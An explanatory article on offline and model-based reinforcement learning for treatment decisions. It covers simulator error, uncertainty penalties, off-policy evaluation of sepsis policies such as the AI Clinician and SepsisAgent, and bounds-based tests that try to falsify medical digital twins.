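Suppose that one of two drugs is harmless and the other has a 1% risk of death each month. The simulator is perfect except that it swaps their risks, so its estimate for each drug is off by one percentage point per month. Each month alive earns a reward of 1, and the effective horizon is 12 months. The harmless drug is therefore worth 12 months and the dangerous one 12/1.11, or about 10.8. The simulator predicts that switching to the dangerous drug would gain the patient 1.2 months, when it would actually lose them 1.2.

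From the lemma, the paper derives a *safe horizon*, the longest effective horizon at which the simulator cannot be ε-exploitable:

H = ½ × [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

If ε is one month, the safe horizon is 11 months with a monthly error of 1% and 5.5 months with an error of 5%. A simpler, slightly stricter rule is that any horizon below √(ε/δ) is safe. Under this rule, looking twice as far ahead requires a simulator with a quarter of the error.

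The formula is hard to apply to patients because δ is the largest error over all states and actions, including ones that no patient in the records experienced. A simulator can be accurate on average and still have a large δ. But the safe horizon is also based on the worst case, like the swapped drugs, so a simulator used beyond it may still rank every plan correctly.

### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

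Most remedies make the AI pessimistic about what the simulator knows least well. They come from *offline* reinforcement learning, in which a program has to learn from a fixed set of records without trying anything new. *MOPO* (2020) replaces the reward r for taking action *a* in state s with a penalised one:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

Here u measures the simulator's uncertainty about what happens next, and λ sets its weight. The table gives u for three of the heart patient's plans, as the standard deviation of the error in percentage points.

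| Plan | Simulated chance of a good outcome | u | Score with λ = 1 | Score with λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 70 | 0.5 | 69.5 | 69 |
| Well-tested alternative | 75 | 1 | 74 | 73 |
| New plan | 78 | 5 | 73 | 68 |

Without a penalty, the AI recommends the new plan. With a penalty weight λ between 0.75 and 10, it recommends the well-tested alternative, and at λ = 2 the new plan ranks below usual care. Above 10, it recommends usual care.

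The mathematical case for the penalty is that a policy's simulated total reward, minus its penalties, can be a lower bound on its real total. This holds if λu at every step is at least as large as the effect of the simulator's error at that step on the total reward. Choosing the policy with the highest penalised score then means choosing the one with the highest guaranteed minimum.

This also limits how much worse the AI's chosen plan can be than usual care. Usual care's simulated result can be below its real result by at most its penalty, and its floor is lower by the penalty again, so the floor is at most twice the penalty below the real result. The chosen plan's floor is at least as high, so the chosen plan can be worse than usual care by no more than that amount. If the penalties in the λ = 2 column were true limits on the error, that would be two points. *MOPO* proves a general version,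 that the learned policy does about as well as the best policy that stays where uncertainty is small.

In practice, nobody has a u that is certain to be large enough. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) explains that calculating the exact limit requires the true value of the policy, which is what the program is meant to estimate. Developers therefore train several copies of the simulator, called an *ensemble*, usually on different random samples of the records, and treat disagreement between the copies as a sign of uncertainty. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this is meant to capture the uncertainty that comes from having too little data, not the randomness that would remain with unlimited data. An AI could also hand the decision to a doctor when the copies disagree.

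The penalty does not always work in practice. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) notes that, in theory, a well-calibrated u and a well-chosen λ should lead only to safe improvements on past practice, but that MOPO often fails to match expert performance even when its training records include it. A medical AI with this weakness could recommend worse treatment than the excellent doctors it learned from.

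### Stopping early and staying close to past practice

A method called MOReL stops a simulation when uncertainty passes a threshold, rather than subtracting points. It treats everything beyond that point as a bad outcome, so the program learns to stay where uncertainty is low. If a plan takes the heart patient into a state the simulator has little data on, such as failing kidneys on a rare combination of drugs, the plan gets no credit for any recovery the simulator would have shown afterwards. The liver-treatment system CaMeWM applies a similar idea to single choices by excluding regimens that doctors would rarely have used.

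Another approach is to simulate only a few steps at a time. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) started each simulation from a real recorded state and ran it briefly. Errors had little time to build up, and the program could still learn from a very large number of short simulations.

They proved that a policy's real result is at least its simulated result minus a margin, which grows with the simulator's error, with the distance between the new policy and the one that produced the data, and with the square of the effective horizon. The corresponding formula for short simulations gave the best guarantee at a length of zero, meaning no simulation at all, because they had assumed the worst about the simulator's error on new policies. When they measured that error, it grew more slowly than they had assumed, especially with more training data, and this justified simulations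 of a few steps.

Janner and colleagues then trained simulated robots. For a one-legged hopping robot, simulating a single step provided much of the benefit. The simulator was accurate enough for 200 steps, but policies that learned from simulations that long did worse, and at 500 steps the errors were too large for effective learning. With short simulations, they found little sign that policies exploited the simulator's errors, and simulated results tended to be lower than real ones.

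Their robots, however, ran each new policy in the test environment and added the results to the data, which would have exposed a trick that worked only in the simulator. A medical AI that learns from old records doesn't get new results that could correct it in this way.

The length of a simulation can also vary from case to case. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) runs each simulation only as far as uncertainty estimates suggest the simulator is reliable. For a patient, this could mean simulating the effects of a common drug for months and those of a rare drug combination for only a few days.

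The program in Spieler and Behnke's *Dream-MPC* (2026) simulates a few short sequences of actions, improves them, carries out only the first action of the best one, observes the result and plans again. Spieler and Behnke compared predicted and actual rewards on only one task, swinging up a two-part pendulum, with three training runs. The differences were small, which suggests little exploitation of the simulator's errors, even though this version of the program had no uncertainty penalty. They think this was probably because the program simulated only a short period and replanned constantly, but they note that simulators of other tasks may be less accurate.

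Replanning could help the heart patient if the first steps are reversible and their effects appear quickly. A doctor can change the dose of a water tablet after a week of weight readings and blood tests, but can't undo an operation. A drug that makes her feel better this month may also shorten her life, which the early results would not show.

Developers can also limit how far the new policy's choices differ from those in the records. This helps because Janner and colleagues' margin shrinks as the new policy gets closer to past practice. For example, the AI might be allowed to adjust doses within the range that doctors normally use, but not to combine drugs in new ways. COMBO, a related method from 2021, lowers the estimated value of unfamiliar actions without measuring uncertainty directly. But staying close to past practice doesn't protect against confounding, which can distort the estimates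 for even the most common treatments.

### When the copies agree and are wrong

Disagreement within an ensemble reveals only errors that differ between its copies. If the copies all learn from the same confounded records, they can all make the same mistake. Five networks trained on the pneumonia data would probably all predict that asthma lowers the risk of death.

Suppose five copies of the heart simulator give the new plan a 77%, 78%, 78%, 78% and 79% chance of a good outcome. Their standard deviation is only 0.7 points, so even with a λ of 2 the plan scores 76.6, above the well-tested alternative's 73. But if doctors had tried the new plan mainly on patients who were likely to do well anyway, her true chance could be 63%. More records of the same kind would bring the five copies closer together without correcting this error.

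Even without a shared bias, disagreement is an imperfect guide to error. Spieler and Behnke tested how well it tracked error on a simulated running dog, one of their harder tasks. Their ensemble estimated the *value* of each state, which is the total reward expected to follow from it. Across test episodes, the rank correlation between disagreement and the actual error in those estimates was 0.68 for two ways of choosing actions and 0.46 for Dream-MPC, where 1 would mean that disagreement ranked the episodes exactly by error. Disagreement was better at identifying episodes that went badly, and its correlation with total reward ranged from −0.80 to −0.93.

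Selection makes such imperfections more harmful. When an AI picks the plan with the best penalised score from many, it will often pick one whose error the penalty underestimates, so the optimizer's curse applies to penalised scores too.

Adding a penalty can also make a good planner worse. Spieler and Behnke added the same small penalty to two existing planners after training. On eight tasks for a simulated humanoid robot, the average score of one planner, TD-MPC2, fell from 761 to 166. Nearly all of the fall came from one task, Reach, where its score dropped from 5,037 to 399. Its average on the other seven tasks fell only from 150 to 133. The other planner, BMPC, also did much worse on Reach, but its average on the other seven rose from 289 to 370. A value of λ that helps one planner can therefore hurt another on the same task, and the developers could tell only by testing them.

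### Errors at the edge of a short simulation

A short simulation has to account for what happens after it ends, and programs usually do this by adding the estimated value of the final state. This creates the *edge-of-reach problem*. If a state appears only at the end of simulations, the program never simulates what follows it and so never corrects its estimated value. When that value is too high, the states leading to it also look too good, and the policy chooses actions that lead to it.

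For example, suppose the AI simulates care in four-week blocks. One plan removes fluid so aggressively that the patient ends the fourth week in a state that no patient in the records reached. She weighs less and breathes more easily, so the AI gives that state a high value. It doesn't simulate the fifth week, when her kidneys might begin to fail.

Picking the best simulated future can pick out errors even if the simulator predicts every step perfectly, because the estimated value of what comes after those steps can be wrong. Copies of the simulator that predict the next step correctly will agree with each other, so a penalty based on their disagreement would be close to zero. An ensemble of value estimates, like the one in Dream-MPC, can measure uncertainty about that later value, but its members can also share an error.

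Spieler and Behnke found a related weakness on the running-dog task. They took value estimates from a version of TD-MPC2 trained without planning ahead and applied them to the behaviour of a much better policy. The estimates were far too low and almost the same for every episode, apparently because the program's training had included no results that good. Estimates for unfamiliar states can therefore be too low as well as too high, and an AI that relies on them may overlook the best plan available.

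### Repairing the simulator

*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) presents a method meant to correct the simulator itself instead of avoiding the places where it is weak. A judge looks at pairs of simulated events and picks the more realistic one, and the method adjusts the simulator to make that event more likely. The judge has to choose by realism because, in a maze for example, a judge who prefers the more successful run might pick one that passes through a wall, which would reinforce the simulator's error.

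RENEW asks mostly about states where the members of an ensemble disagree. In 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 judgments raised the share of moves that the simulator predicted correctly from 87.6% to 97.2%. Asking about randomly chosen states raised it to 93.2%. But judgments carry much less information than real observations. Simulators trained from scratch, without RENEW's method of choosing questions, needed about a million judgments to learn as much as they could from 1,000 observed moves.

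The judge in these experiments was a program that knew the correct answer, and the test environments were small. Bhamidipaty and colleagues also measured prediction errors but didn't check whether the repaired simulator still ranked any worse policy above a better one, which a few remaining errors could cause.

Medicine would be a harder test. A doctor could reject a simulated future in which the heart patient loses ten kilos of fluid overnight, just as anyone could reject one in which a player walks through a wall. But the patient could realistically be well after a year or back in hospital, and comparing those two futures would not tell the doctor whether the chance of the first is 78% or 70%. RENEW would also choose few questions about an error that every copy of the simulator shares, because it chooses questions on which the copies disagree.

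### What caution costs

Pessimism protects the patient from plans that look good by mistake, but it also rejects good new plans. If the simulated 75% and 78% in the table were both right, she would lose three percentage points by choosing the well-tested alternative. Raising λ makes such losses more likely but lets fewer errors through. The records alone are not enough to choose the right balance, because they include too few patients on the new plan to show whether its estimate is wrong.

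One less restrictive approach is to let the program explore more freely inside the simulator. *Optimistic Model Rollouts for Pessimistic Offline Policy Optimization* (2024) trains one policy with a bonus for visiting uncertain states, then uses the simulations it generates to train a second policy that is penalized for uncertainty. The second policy learns from a wider range of actions, but the penalty still steers it away from uncertain ones. Because all of this exploration is simulated, it adds no evidence about how the new plan affects real patients.

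If the AI's recommendations then determine who gets the new plan, the shortage of evidence can last indefinitely. Patients don't get the plan because of the penalty, so no new outcomes enter the records, the copies of the simulator keep giving different predictions, and the penalty stays high. To find out whether the plan's 78% is accurate, doctors would have to give the plan to some patients despite the penalty, preferably in a trial.

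## Can recommendations be scored on old records?

*Off-policy evaluation* uses the records of patients whom doctors treated in their usual way to estimate how well a new treatment policy would work before anyone tries it on patients. Much of the research concerns sepsis in intensive care, where doctors repeatedly choose doses of fluid and of *vasopressors*, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Doctors disagree about the best doses, and large public databases record what they gave and which patients survived.

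### Weighting the patients who match

Suppose 100 patients are in the same recorded condition. Doctors give a drug to half of them, and 40 of those 50 survive. A new policy would give the drug to everyone. *Importance sampling* estimates the policy's result by giving each treated patient a weight of 2 and each untreated patient a weight of 0. The treated patients then represent all 100, and the estimate is 2 × 40/100, or 80% survival.

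With several decisions, the weights multiply. For a patient with n decisions, the weight is:

w = π(a₁|s₁)/μ(a₁|s₁) × … × π(aₙ|sₙ)/μ(aₙ|sₙ)

Here π(a₁|s₁) is the probability that the new policy would choose the action the patient received at the first step, given her state then, and μ(a₁|s₁) is the probability that doctors would choose it. The policy's estimated value is the average of w × R over all patients, where R is the patient's total reward, such as 1 for survival and 0 for death.

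Suppose there are ten decisions, and doctors choose the recommended action half the time at each one. About one record in a thousand, or (1/2)¹⁰, matches the policy throughout. Each matching record has a weight of 1,024, and the rest have a weight of zero. A database of 10,000 patients would contain about ten matches. If 12 patients happen to match and 9 of them survive, the estimated survival rate is 92%. If 8 match and 6 survive, it is 61%, although three quarters of the matching patients survived in both cases. If all 12 survived, the estimate would be 123%, which is impossible for a survival rate.

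*Weighted* importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients, which gives 75% in both of the first two cases. The estimate varies less, but it has some bias in small samples. It also still depends on very few people. With 9 survivors out of 12, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 95%. A *per-decision* version weights each reward only by the decisions made up to that point. This helps in diabetes, where every blood sugar reading can count as a reward, but it helps less in sepsis, where the most important outcome comes at the end.

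### Filling the gaps with a simulator

Analysts make a *model-based* estimate by building a simulator from the records, running the new policy in it and averaging the results. This method doesn't need matching patients, and its estimates vary less from sample to sample, but they include all of the simulator's errors. If the policy was also learned in that simulator, those errors may be the reason for its high score.

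A *doubly robust* estimate starts with the simulator's prediction and corrects it with real outcomes. For a single decision:

estimate = average predicted outcome under the new policy + average of w × (actual outcome − predicted outcome)

Suppose the simulator predicts that 90% of the 100 patients would survive with the drug, including 45 of the 50 who received it, but only 40 of those 50 survive. The correction is 2 × (40 − 45)/100, or −10 percentage points, which lowers the estimate to 80%. The method is called doubly robust because it is right on average if either the simulator or the estimated probabilities of the doctors' choices are right. For a sequence of decisions, analysts apply the same correction at every step, working back from the last. The corrections depend on patients whose treatment matched the recommendation, so with few matches the estimate can be erratic or keep much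 of the simulator's error.

All of these methods assume that the records contain everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the outcome. Suppose the drug does nothing. Half of the 100 patients are sturdy and have an 80% chance of survival, and the other half are frail and have a 60% chance. Doctors can see the difference and give the drug only to sturdy patients, but the records don't show who is frail. The true survival rate is 70% whether everyone or nobody gets the drug, but importance sampling estimates 80% if everyone gets it and 60% if nobody does. A simulator trained on these records predicts the same 80% and 60%, so the doubly robust correction is zero.

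### The AI Clinician

The best-known policy of this kind is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues presented in *Nature Medicine* in 2018. Ji, Oberst and colleagues rebuilt it from the published code and describe it in *Trajectory Inspection* (2020). The AI Clinician divides a stay in intensive care into up to 20 four-hour steps. At each step, it assigns the patient to one of 750 groups with similar measurements, then recommends one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. The reward is +100 if the patient is alive after 90 days and −100 if not.

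*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) reports that the developers learned a policy for each of 500 ways of grouping the patients, scored the policies by weighted importance sampling, and kept the one with the highest lower confidence limit. Using the lower limit penalises uncertain scores, but the best of 500 will still tend to owe part of its score to chance. The chosen policy recommended more vasopressor and less fluid than doctors had given.

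Three of the AI Clinician's developers had helped write a warning about such scores earlier that year. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) trained policies on the records of 19,275 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the Boston database. The policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors had treated nearly all such patients aggressively, and many had died anyway. Because the algorithm had no data on what happens to these patients without treatment, it rated minimal treatment above the aggressive treatments, whose poor results were known.

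The recommended doses also depended on chance, even when the records and the algorithm stayed the same. The team sorted patients into 100 groups with a standard method that starts from a random guess, then learned a policy from the groups. When they repeated this with four other random starts, the new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 groups instead of 100, agreement fell to 14%.

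### A score better than no deaths

Gottesman and colleagues then scored a learned policy in several ways. They used the same rewards as the AI Clinician, with a discount of 5% for each four-hour step before the outcome. About 21% of the patients had died, and the average stay was 13 steps, so the doctors' own score should be about:

0.95¹³ × (79 − 21) ≈ 30

If nobody had died, the score would have been about 50. The model-based estimate for the learned policy was near 70, which would require every patient to survive and the average stay to shrink by about half. Someone who saw only the scores of 70 and 30 might think the policy was a great advance.

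Importance sampling had the opposite weakness of relying on a few unusual patients. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had a weight above zero, and their stays averaged 3.7 steps instead of 13. Even a policy that always made the doctors' most common choice would have matched only 167 patients. The unweighted estimates were wrong by many orders of magnitude.

A weighted doubly robust estimate suggested that the learned policy was better than the doctors. When the team switched to a weighted method that didn't use a simulator, that advantage disappeared, and a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors scored best. That policy could be scored only on patients who had received neither, and they had been less ill to begin with.

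Some researchers use a simpler test. They plot patients' death rate against the gap between the dose they got and the dose the policy recommends, and count it in the policy's favor if deaths are lowest where the gap is zero. Gottesman and colleagues got similar U-shaped curves for policies that recommended random treatment or no treatment at all. This happened because sicker patients get higher doses, and most recommended doses were so small on the scale of the plot that the gap mainly reflected how much a patient had received.

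### The critics and the reply

In 2019, Russell Jeter and three colleagues published a critique of the AI Clinician. They built their own version and found that never giving drugs outscored the doctors in most of their runs, which made them doubt the AI's score too. *How Consistent Are Clinicians?* (Park, Sivaraman and Perer, 2024) summarises another concern from the critique, that the algorithm may learn to recommend something dangerous. This is because common treatments for very ill patients consistently have poor results, whereas estimates for rare treatments are noisy and can be high by luck.

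Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the critics had used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments. They agreed that the score for never giving drugs reflects only the healthiest patients. But they argued that the same bias would have made the AI Clinician mostly recommend no drugs, whereas it recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. They added that in 513 of the 750 patient groups, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time. They also called the system "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

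The reply shows that the AI Clinician had not simply learned to withhold drugs, but not that the patients who matched its recommendations were typical. Gottesman and colleagues' 25 patients suggest they may not have been. An action that doctors choose 5% of the time is common enough to study on its own, but if every recommended action were that rare, only one patient in 8,000 would match its recommendations for three steps in a row.

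Komorowski and colleagues also checked their simulator by simulating the doctors' usual treatment. In the simulation, 22.47% of patients died, compared with 22.5% in reality, and the average length of stay was also nearly right. But this tests only the simulator's forecasts under usual care, not its forecasts under the treatments the AI would have chosen instead.

A trial has since tested giving patients less fluid and starting vasopressors earlier. According to MRINZ's *Landmark Australasian study finds no survival benefit from earlier vasopressors*, survival after 90 days was similar with or without this approach, though fewer of the patients who got vasopressors early had fluid on the lungs. The trial compared two general strategies, so it did not test whether the AI Clinician's advice for particular patients would have helped them.

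### Reading the simulated futures

Ji and colleagues suggest having clinicians read simulated stays beside the patient's real medical record. They looked for cases where their copy of the AI Clinician recommended unusually aggressive treatment or predicted a surprisingly good outcome.

One patient was recovering well from heart bypass surgery. Doctors usually gave patients in her state a little fluid and no vasopressor, but the policy recommended large doses of both. Only six patients in the data had received that treatment in that state, and all six survived. Of the 161 who had received the usual treatment, 148 (92%) survived. Even if the aggressive treatment were no better, six out of six would survive about 60% of the time, so the policy may well have learned from luck. The original developers had removed actions taken fewer than five times, but that cutoff was too low to exclude this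 one.

The other patient had advanced lung cancer and died within 90 days. He survived in all five simulated futures, although the simulated treatment with fluids and vasopressors could have done little for the tumour.

These cases led the team to faults that affected many patients. Among simulated patients who survived and left intensive care, 53% were still on vasopressors when they left, compared with 5% in the real records. Doctors normally wean patients off these drugs before discharge. The simulator also ended too many stays early, which the team couldn't see from the average length of stay because that was accurate. The error arose partly because the developers had cut off long records after 20 steps and treated the cut as the end of the stay.

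Inspection works well for catching events that a doctor knows are implausible. It is less useful when a simulated recovery looks ordinary but the simulator exaggerates how often the treatment produces it. Clinicians can also miss faults outside the few cases they have time to read.

### Can the records show what treatment does?

Park, Sivaraman and Perer trained models on 33,779 intensive care patients to predict how the severity of their illness would change over the next 6 to 18 hours. The models predicted almost as well without the patients' fluid and vasopressor doses as with them. Doctors may treat similar patients too similarly for the effects to show, moderate differences in dose may not matter much, or the models may have failed to use the doses properly. Whatever the reason, a simulator could score well at predicting these patients' next measurements while having learned almost nothing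 about treatment.

*Position* (2024), which calls for a reassessment of reinforcement learning for treatment decisions, reports more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on sepsis data. The algorithms' performance varied greatly with the evaluation measure and with how the researchers defined states, actions and rewards. In some set-ups, random treatment scored better than the learned policies.

### A narrower question: when to start vasopressin

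Patients in septic shock, whose blood pressure has fallen dangerously low, usually get a vasopressor called norepinephrine first. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS; Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) used 14,453 such patients to learn and test a rule for when to add a second drug, vasopressin. Old records are better suited to testing this rule than one with 25 options, because a single yes-or-no decision each hour is more likely to match the treatment a patient received.

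The team learned the rule from 3,608 patients in California and tested it on 10,217 patients at 227 other hospitals. It recommended starting vasopressin in 87% of them, while only 31% actually got it, and usually at a lower dose of norepinephrine. The rule also scored higher than the doctors' decisions by weighted importance sampling. But it was a large departure from practice, since its recommendation on whether to give vasopressin at all differed from what the doctors did for at least 56% of patients.

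The study compared patients whose doctors happened to act as the rule recommends with patients whose doctors did not. Its main result is an odds ratio for death of 0.81. If 40% of patients die when their treatment differs from the rule, this corresponds to about 35% when it matches. Both groups received usual care, so CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* is wrong to describe the result as a 19% reduction in the odds compared with usual care.

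The doctors may have had reasons that the records don't contain. The *E-value* measures how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain the whole result. Because death was common, the calculation first converts the odds ratio into an approximate risk ratio, √0.81 = 0.90, and inverts it to get 1.11. Then:

E = 1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11) ≈ 1.46

A hidden factor could therefore account for the result if it had a risk ratio of 1.46 with both the treatment and death, beyond what the recorded factors explain. For the weaker end of the confidence interval, an odds ratio of 0.91, the same formula gives only 1.27.

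Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, list several factors that the study did not capture, including the choice of antibiotics and whether doctors had controlled the source of the infection. They also question the reward, which subtracted 20 points for a death but added a point when the norepinephrine dose fell. Over a long stay, these small rewards can add up to more than the penalty for dying. The simple rules that the study used for comparison started vasopressin later than current guidelines suggest, which made them weak baselines.

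Randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs put the risk ratio for death at 0.95, with a confidence interval from 0.87 to 1.04. That interval is consistent with an effect as large as the one in OVISS, and also with no effect. The trials mostly tested whether to use these drugs rather than when, and Murray and colleagues note some evidence that timing matters. But *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* (Rimawi, 2025) describes another analysis in which survival depended on how ill patients were when they started vasopressin, not on the exact timing. If doctors add the drug late mainly when a patient is getting worse, early treatment will look better than it is.

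Such results can influence practice before anyone has settled the question. The clinical review *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* already cites OVISS in support of earlier vasopressin, while *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes a randomised trial comparing earlier with later use.

### Agents that simulate before they prescribe

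Newer systems have a language model run the simulator. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents SepsisAgent, which proposes several doses of fluid and vasopressor, simulates the patient's next four hours under each, and may try others before prescribing. The team trained the simulator on sepsis patients from MIMIC-IV. They then trained the agent, first to imitate doctors' decisions and then to earn rewards inside the simulator.

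The evaluation used 725 old stays from the same database. The table gives some of the scores. The columns use different scales, so the numbers are comparable only within a column.

| Who chooses the treatment | Doubly robust | Weighted importance sampling | Weighted, per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 5.06 | 5.27 | 10.82 |
| AI Clinician | 5.98 | 9.94 | 9.88 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.17 | 9.09 | 13.98 |
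| Gemini 3 Flash with the simulator | 4.05 | 10.01 | 11.33 |
| SepsisAgent | 10.01 | 11.14 | 23.40 |

SepsisAgent scored higher than the doctors on all three measures, but results for other systems vary by measure. The AI Clinician scores almost twice as high as the doctors on one measure and lower than them on another. Access to the simulator halves Gemini's score on one measure and raises it on another. The results don't include confidence intervals or the number of matching patients. If matches were as rare as in Gottesman and colleagues' test, about five of the 725 stays would count. There may be more because SepsisAgent had learned partly from doctors' choices.

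The team also checked the prescriptions directly. SepsisAgent followed their sepsis guidelines 98% of the time, compared with 95% for doctors, but its training had penalised violations. On a separate safety check that played no part in training, SepsisAgent made the fewest extreme errors, such as giving a high vasopressor dose to a patient whose blood pressure was already high. In a review of 241 stays with four medical experts, general-purpose language models using the simulator overdosed patients in 7% to 10% of stays, often to raise blood pressure quickly. SepsisAgent did so in 0.8%. This is good evidence that its training prevented one kind of mistake, but an agent can avoid extreme doses without saving more patients than doctors do.

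One of the paper's examples shows why the simulator needs inspection too. For a 76-year-old man, SepsisAgent simulates the effects of three doses of fluid. His simulated platelet count falls from 151 to 59 within four hours on the low dose but rises to 220 on the medium one. The agent prescribes the highest dose, which has the best simulated blood pressure and lactate (a sign of how well blood is reaching the tissues). The next set of simulated results includes a liver enzyme level of −10.7, which is impossible. Wu, Yan and colleagues say the system is for research, not clinical decisions.

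### How much weight a score can bear

Researchers can use old records to compare policies that differ in a few decisions, when many patients received each option and doctors recorded why they chose it. Gottesman and colleagues recommend staying close to existing practice for this reason. They also suggest policies that allow several acceptable actions at each step, so that more patients' treatment matches the policy and the doctor makes the final choice. Under these conditions, a good score is a reason to test the policy in a trial.

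The score means little unless developers also report how many patients it depends on and score random treatment and no treatment the same way. If random treatment or no treatment scores as well as the new policy, the method can't distinguish good treatment from bad on these records.

The heart patient's choice of plan is easier to score than sepsis treatment if it is a single decision. If 200 similar patients had gone on the new plan, all 200 would count, and a success rate of 78% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. But if the plan also included a monthly decision about her drugs, and doctors made the same choice as the AI 80% of the time, only about 14 of the 200 would match for the whole year. Even thousands of matches would not correct for hidden confounding.

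## How can a simulator be tested on outcomes nobody observed?

Records alone can sometimes show that the heart patient's predicted 78% chance of doing well on the new plan is wrong, but they cannot confirm that it is right. In *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2026) therefore build a test that looks for wrong predictions instead of trying to confirm correct ones.

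A simulator can be defined as correct if, for every starting state and every sequence of treatments, the simulated outcomes have the same distribution as the outcomes real patients in that state would have if all of them got those treatments. It doesn't have to predict what happens to any particular patient. If some patients did not get the treatments in question, no number of records can establish that a simulator meets this standard unless analysts assume that there is no hidden confounding. Those patients might have done much better or much worse on the treatments than the patients who got them, and the records would look the same either way.

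Cornish and colleagues therefore try to prove the simulator wrong by looking for predictions that could not be right, whatever the unobserved outcomes would have been.

### The range that records allow

The economist Charles Manski published the basic calculation in 1990. Suppose that out of a large group of patients like the heart patient, 20% went on the new plan, and 90% of those did well. That makes 18% of the whole group. Nobody knows how the other 80% would have done on the plan. If none of them had done well, the success rate for the whole group would have been 18%, and if all of them had, it would have been 98%. In general, if a share p of patients got the plan and a share q of those did well:

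p × q ≤ success rate if everyone got the plan ≤ p × q + (1 − p)

A simulator that predicts a 10% success rate for this group is wrong, whatever reasons doctors had for choosing the plan. A prediction of 78% passes the test, but so would 20% or 97%, so passing says very little about whether the simulator is accurate. More records of the same kind would not help much, because the width of the range is 1 − p, which depends only on the share of patients who got the plan.

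Comparing two plans is harder still. Suppose another 70% of the group were on usual care, and 70% of those did well. If everyone had been on usual care, the success rate would have been between 49% and 79%. The new plan could therefore be anywhere from 61 points worse than usual care (18 − 79) to 49 points better (98 − 49). A range calculated this way always includes zero, whatever the plans and records, so it can rule out extreme claims about the difference but can never show that one plan is better.

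Analysts can narrow the range by making more assumptions. If doctors are confident that between 60% and 90% of the untreated patients would have done well on the new plan, the overall success rate must be between 66% and 90%. A prediction of 95% would then be too high, provided the doctors are right. Cornish and colleagues leave such assumptions out of their main test because a wrong one could lead them to reject a correct simulator.

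### When treatment changes along the way

Manski's range becomes very wide for a long sequence of treatments, because few patients follow any particular sequence to the end. Cornish and colleagues narrowed it by looking at how patients were doing during treatment.

Suppose a plan starts with a standard dose of a water tablet and doubles it after a month. Of 100 patients, 90 start on the standard dose. A month later, 30 of the 90 have gained weight, a sign that fluid is building up, and doctors double the dose for 24 of them. They double it for only 6 of the other 60. Thus 30 patients follow the whole plan, so Manski's range for its success rate is 70 percentage points wide.

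An analyst might want a range just for patients who would gain weight in the first month. But nobody knows which of the 10 patients who never started on the standard dose would have gained weight on it. Cornish and colleagues prove that the analyst can safely keep all 10. She checks each patient's measurements only up to the point where treatment departed from the plan. For patients whose treatment did depart from it, she assumes the worst possible outcome to get the lower limit and the best to get the upper one.

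This leaves 40 patients: the 10 who never started and the 30 who gained weight. If 18 of the 24 who followed the whole plan did well, the success rate for patients who would gain weight is between 45% (18/40) and 85% (34/40). The range is 40 points wide instead of 70 because doctors usually doubled the dose for patients who had gained weight. The team proves that no narrower range is possible without further assumptions.

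### Testing the Pulse Physiology Engine

Cornish and colleagues applied their method to Pulse, an open-source simulator of the human body used for medical training and research. They compared it with MIMIC-III records of 11,677 sepsis patients' first four hours in intensive care. The treatments were the same 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses that the AI Clinician chooses from.

Each test concerned one measurement, such as blood sodium, at a certain hour, after a certain sequence of doses, in a group of patients defined by age, sex and earlier values of that measurement. The team capped very high and very low values because the method needs a best and worst case. For each of 721 combinations, they tested two hypotheses, that Pulse's average was at least the lower limit and that it was at most the upper one. They used 5% of the patients to choose the combinations and the rest to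 test the hypotheses.

If all 1,442 hypotheses were true and the team had tested each at the usual 5% level, they might have wrongly rejected about 72 by chance. They instead used Holm's method, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. It rejects the first hypothesis if its p-value is below 0.05/1,442, or about 0.00003, the second if its p-value is below 0.05/1,441, and so on, stopping when one misses its threshold. This keeps the chance of even one false rejection at or below 5%.

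The team rejected 85 hypotheses:

| Measurement | Hypotheses tested | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Chloride | 94 | 24 |
| Sodium | 94 | 21 |
| Potassium | 94 | 13 |
| Skin temperature | 86 | 10 |
| Calcium | 88 | 5 |
| Glucose | 96 | 5 |
| Carbon dioxide in arterial blood | 70 | 3 |
| Bicarbonate | 90 | 2 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 154 | 2 |

The tests rejected none of the hypotheses about heart rate or breathing rate, though there were more than 160 about each. With Manski's original ranges, which don't account for how patients were doing after the start, the tests rejected only 22 of 690 hypotheses.

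Pulse's values for chloride and skin temperature were consistently too low, and those for sodium and glucose consistently too high, so a developer knows where to look. All but two of the rejections concern measurements that Pulse starts at a default value. In the version the team tested, users could set a patient's initial heart rate and blood pressure, but not her sodium. Some of the errors may therefore come from these defaults rather than from how Pulse simulates treatment.

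The other 1,357 predictions could still be wrong. The team calculated its confidence intervals with a very cautious method, and a common approximate method raised the number of rejections to 281. Many of the ranges were also wide.

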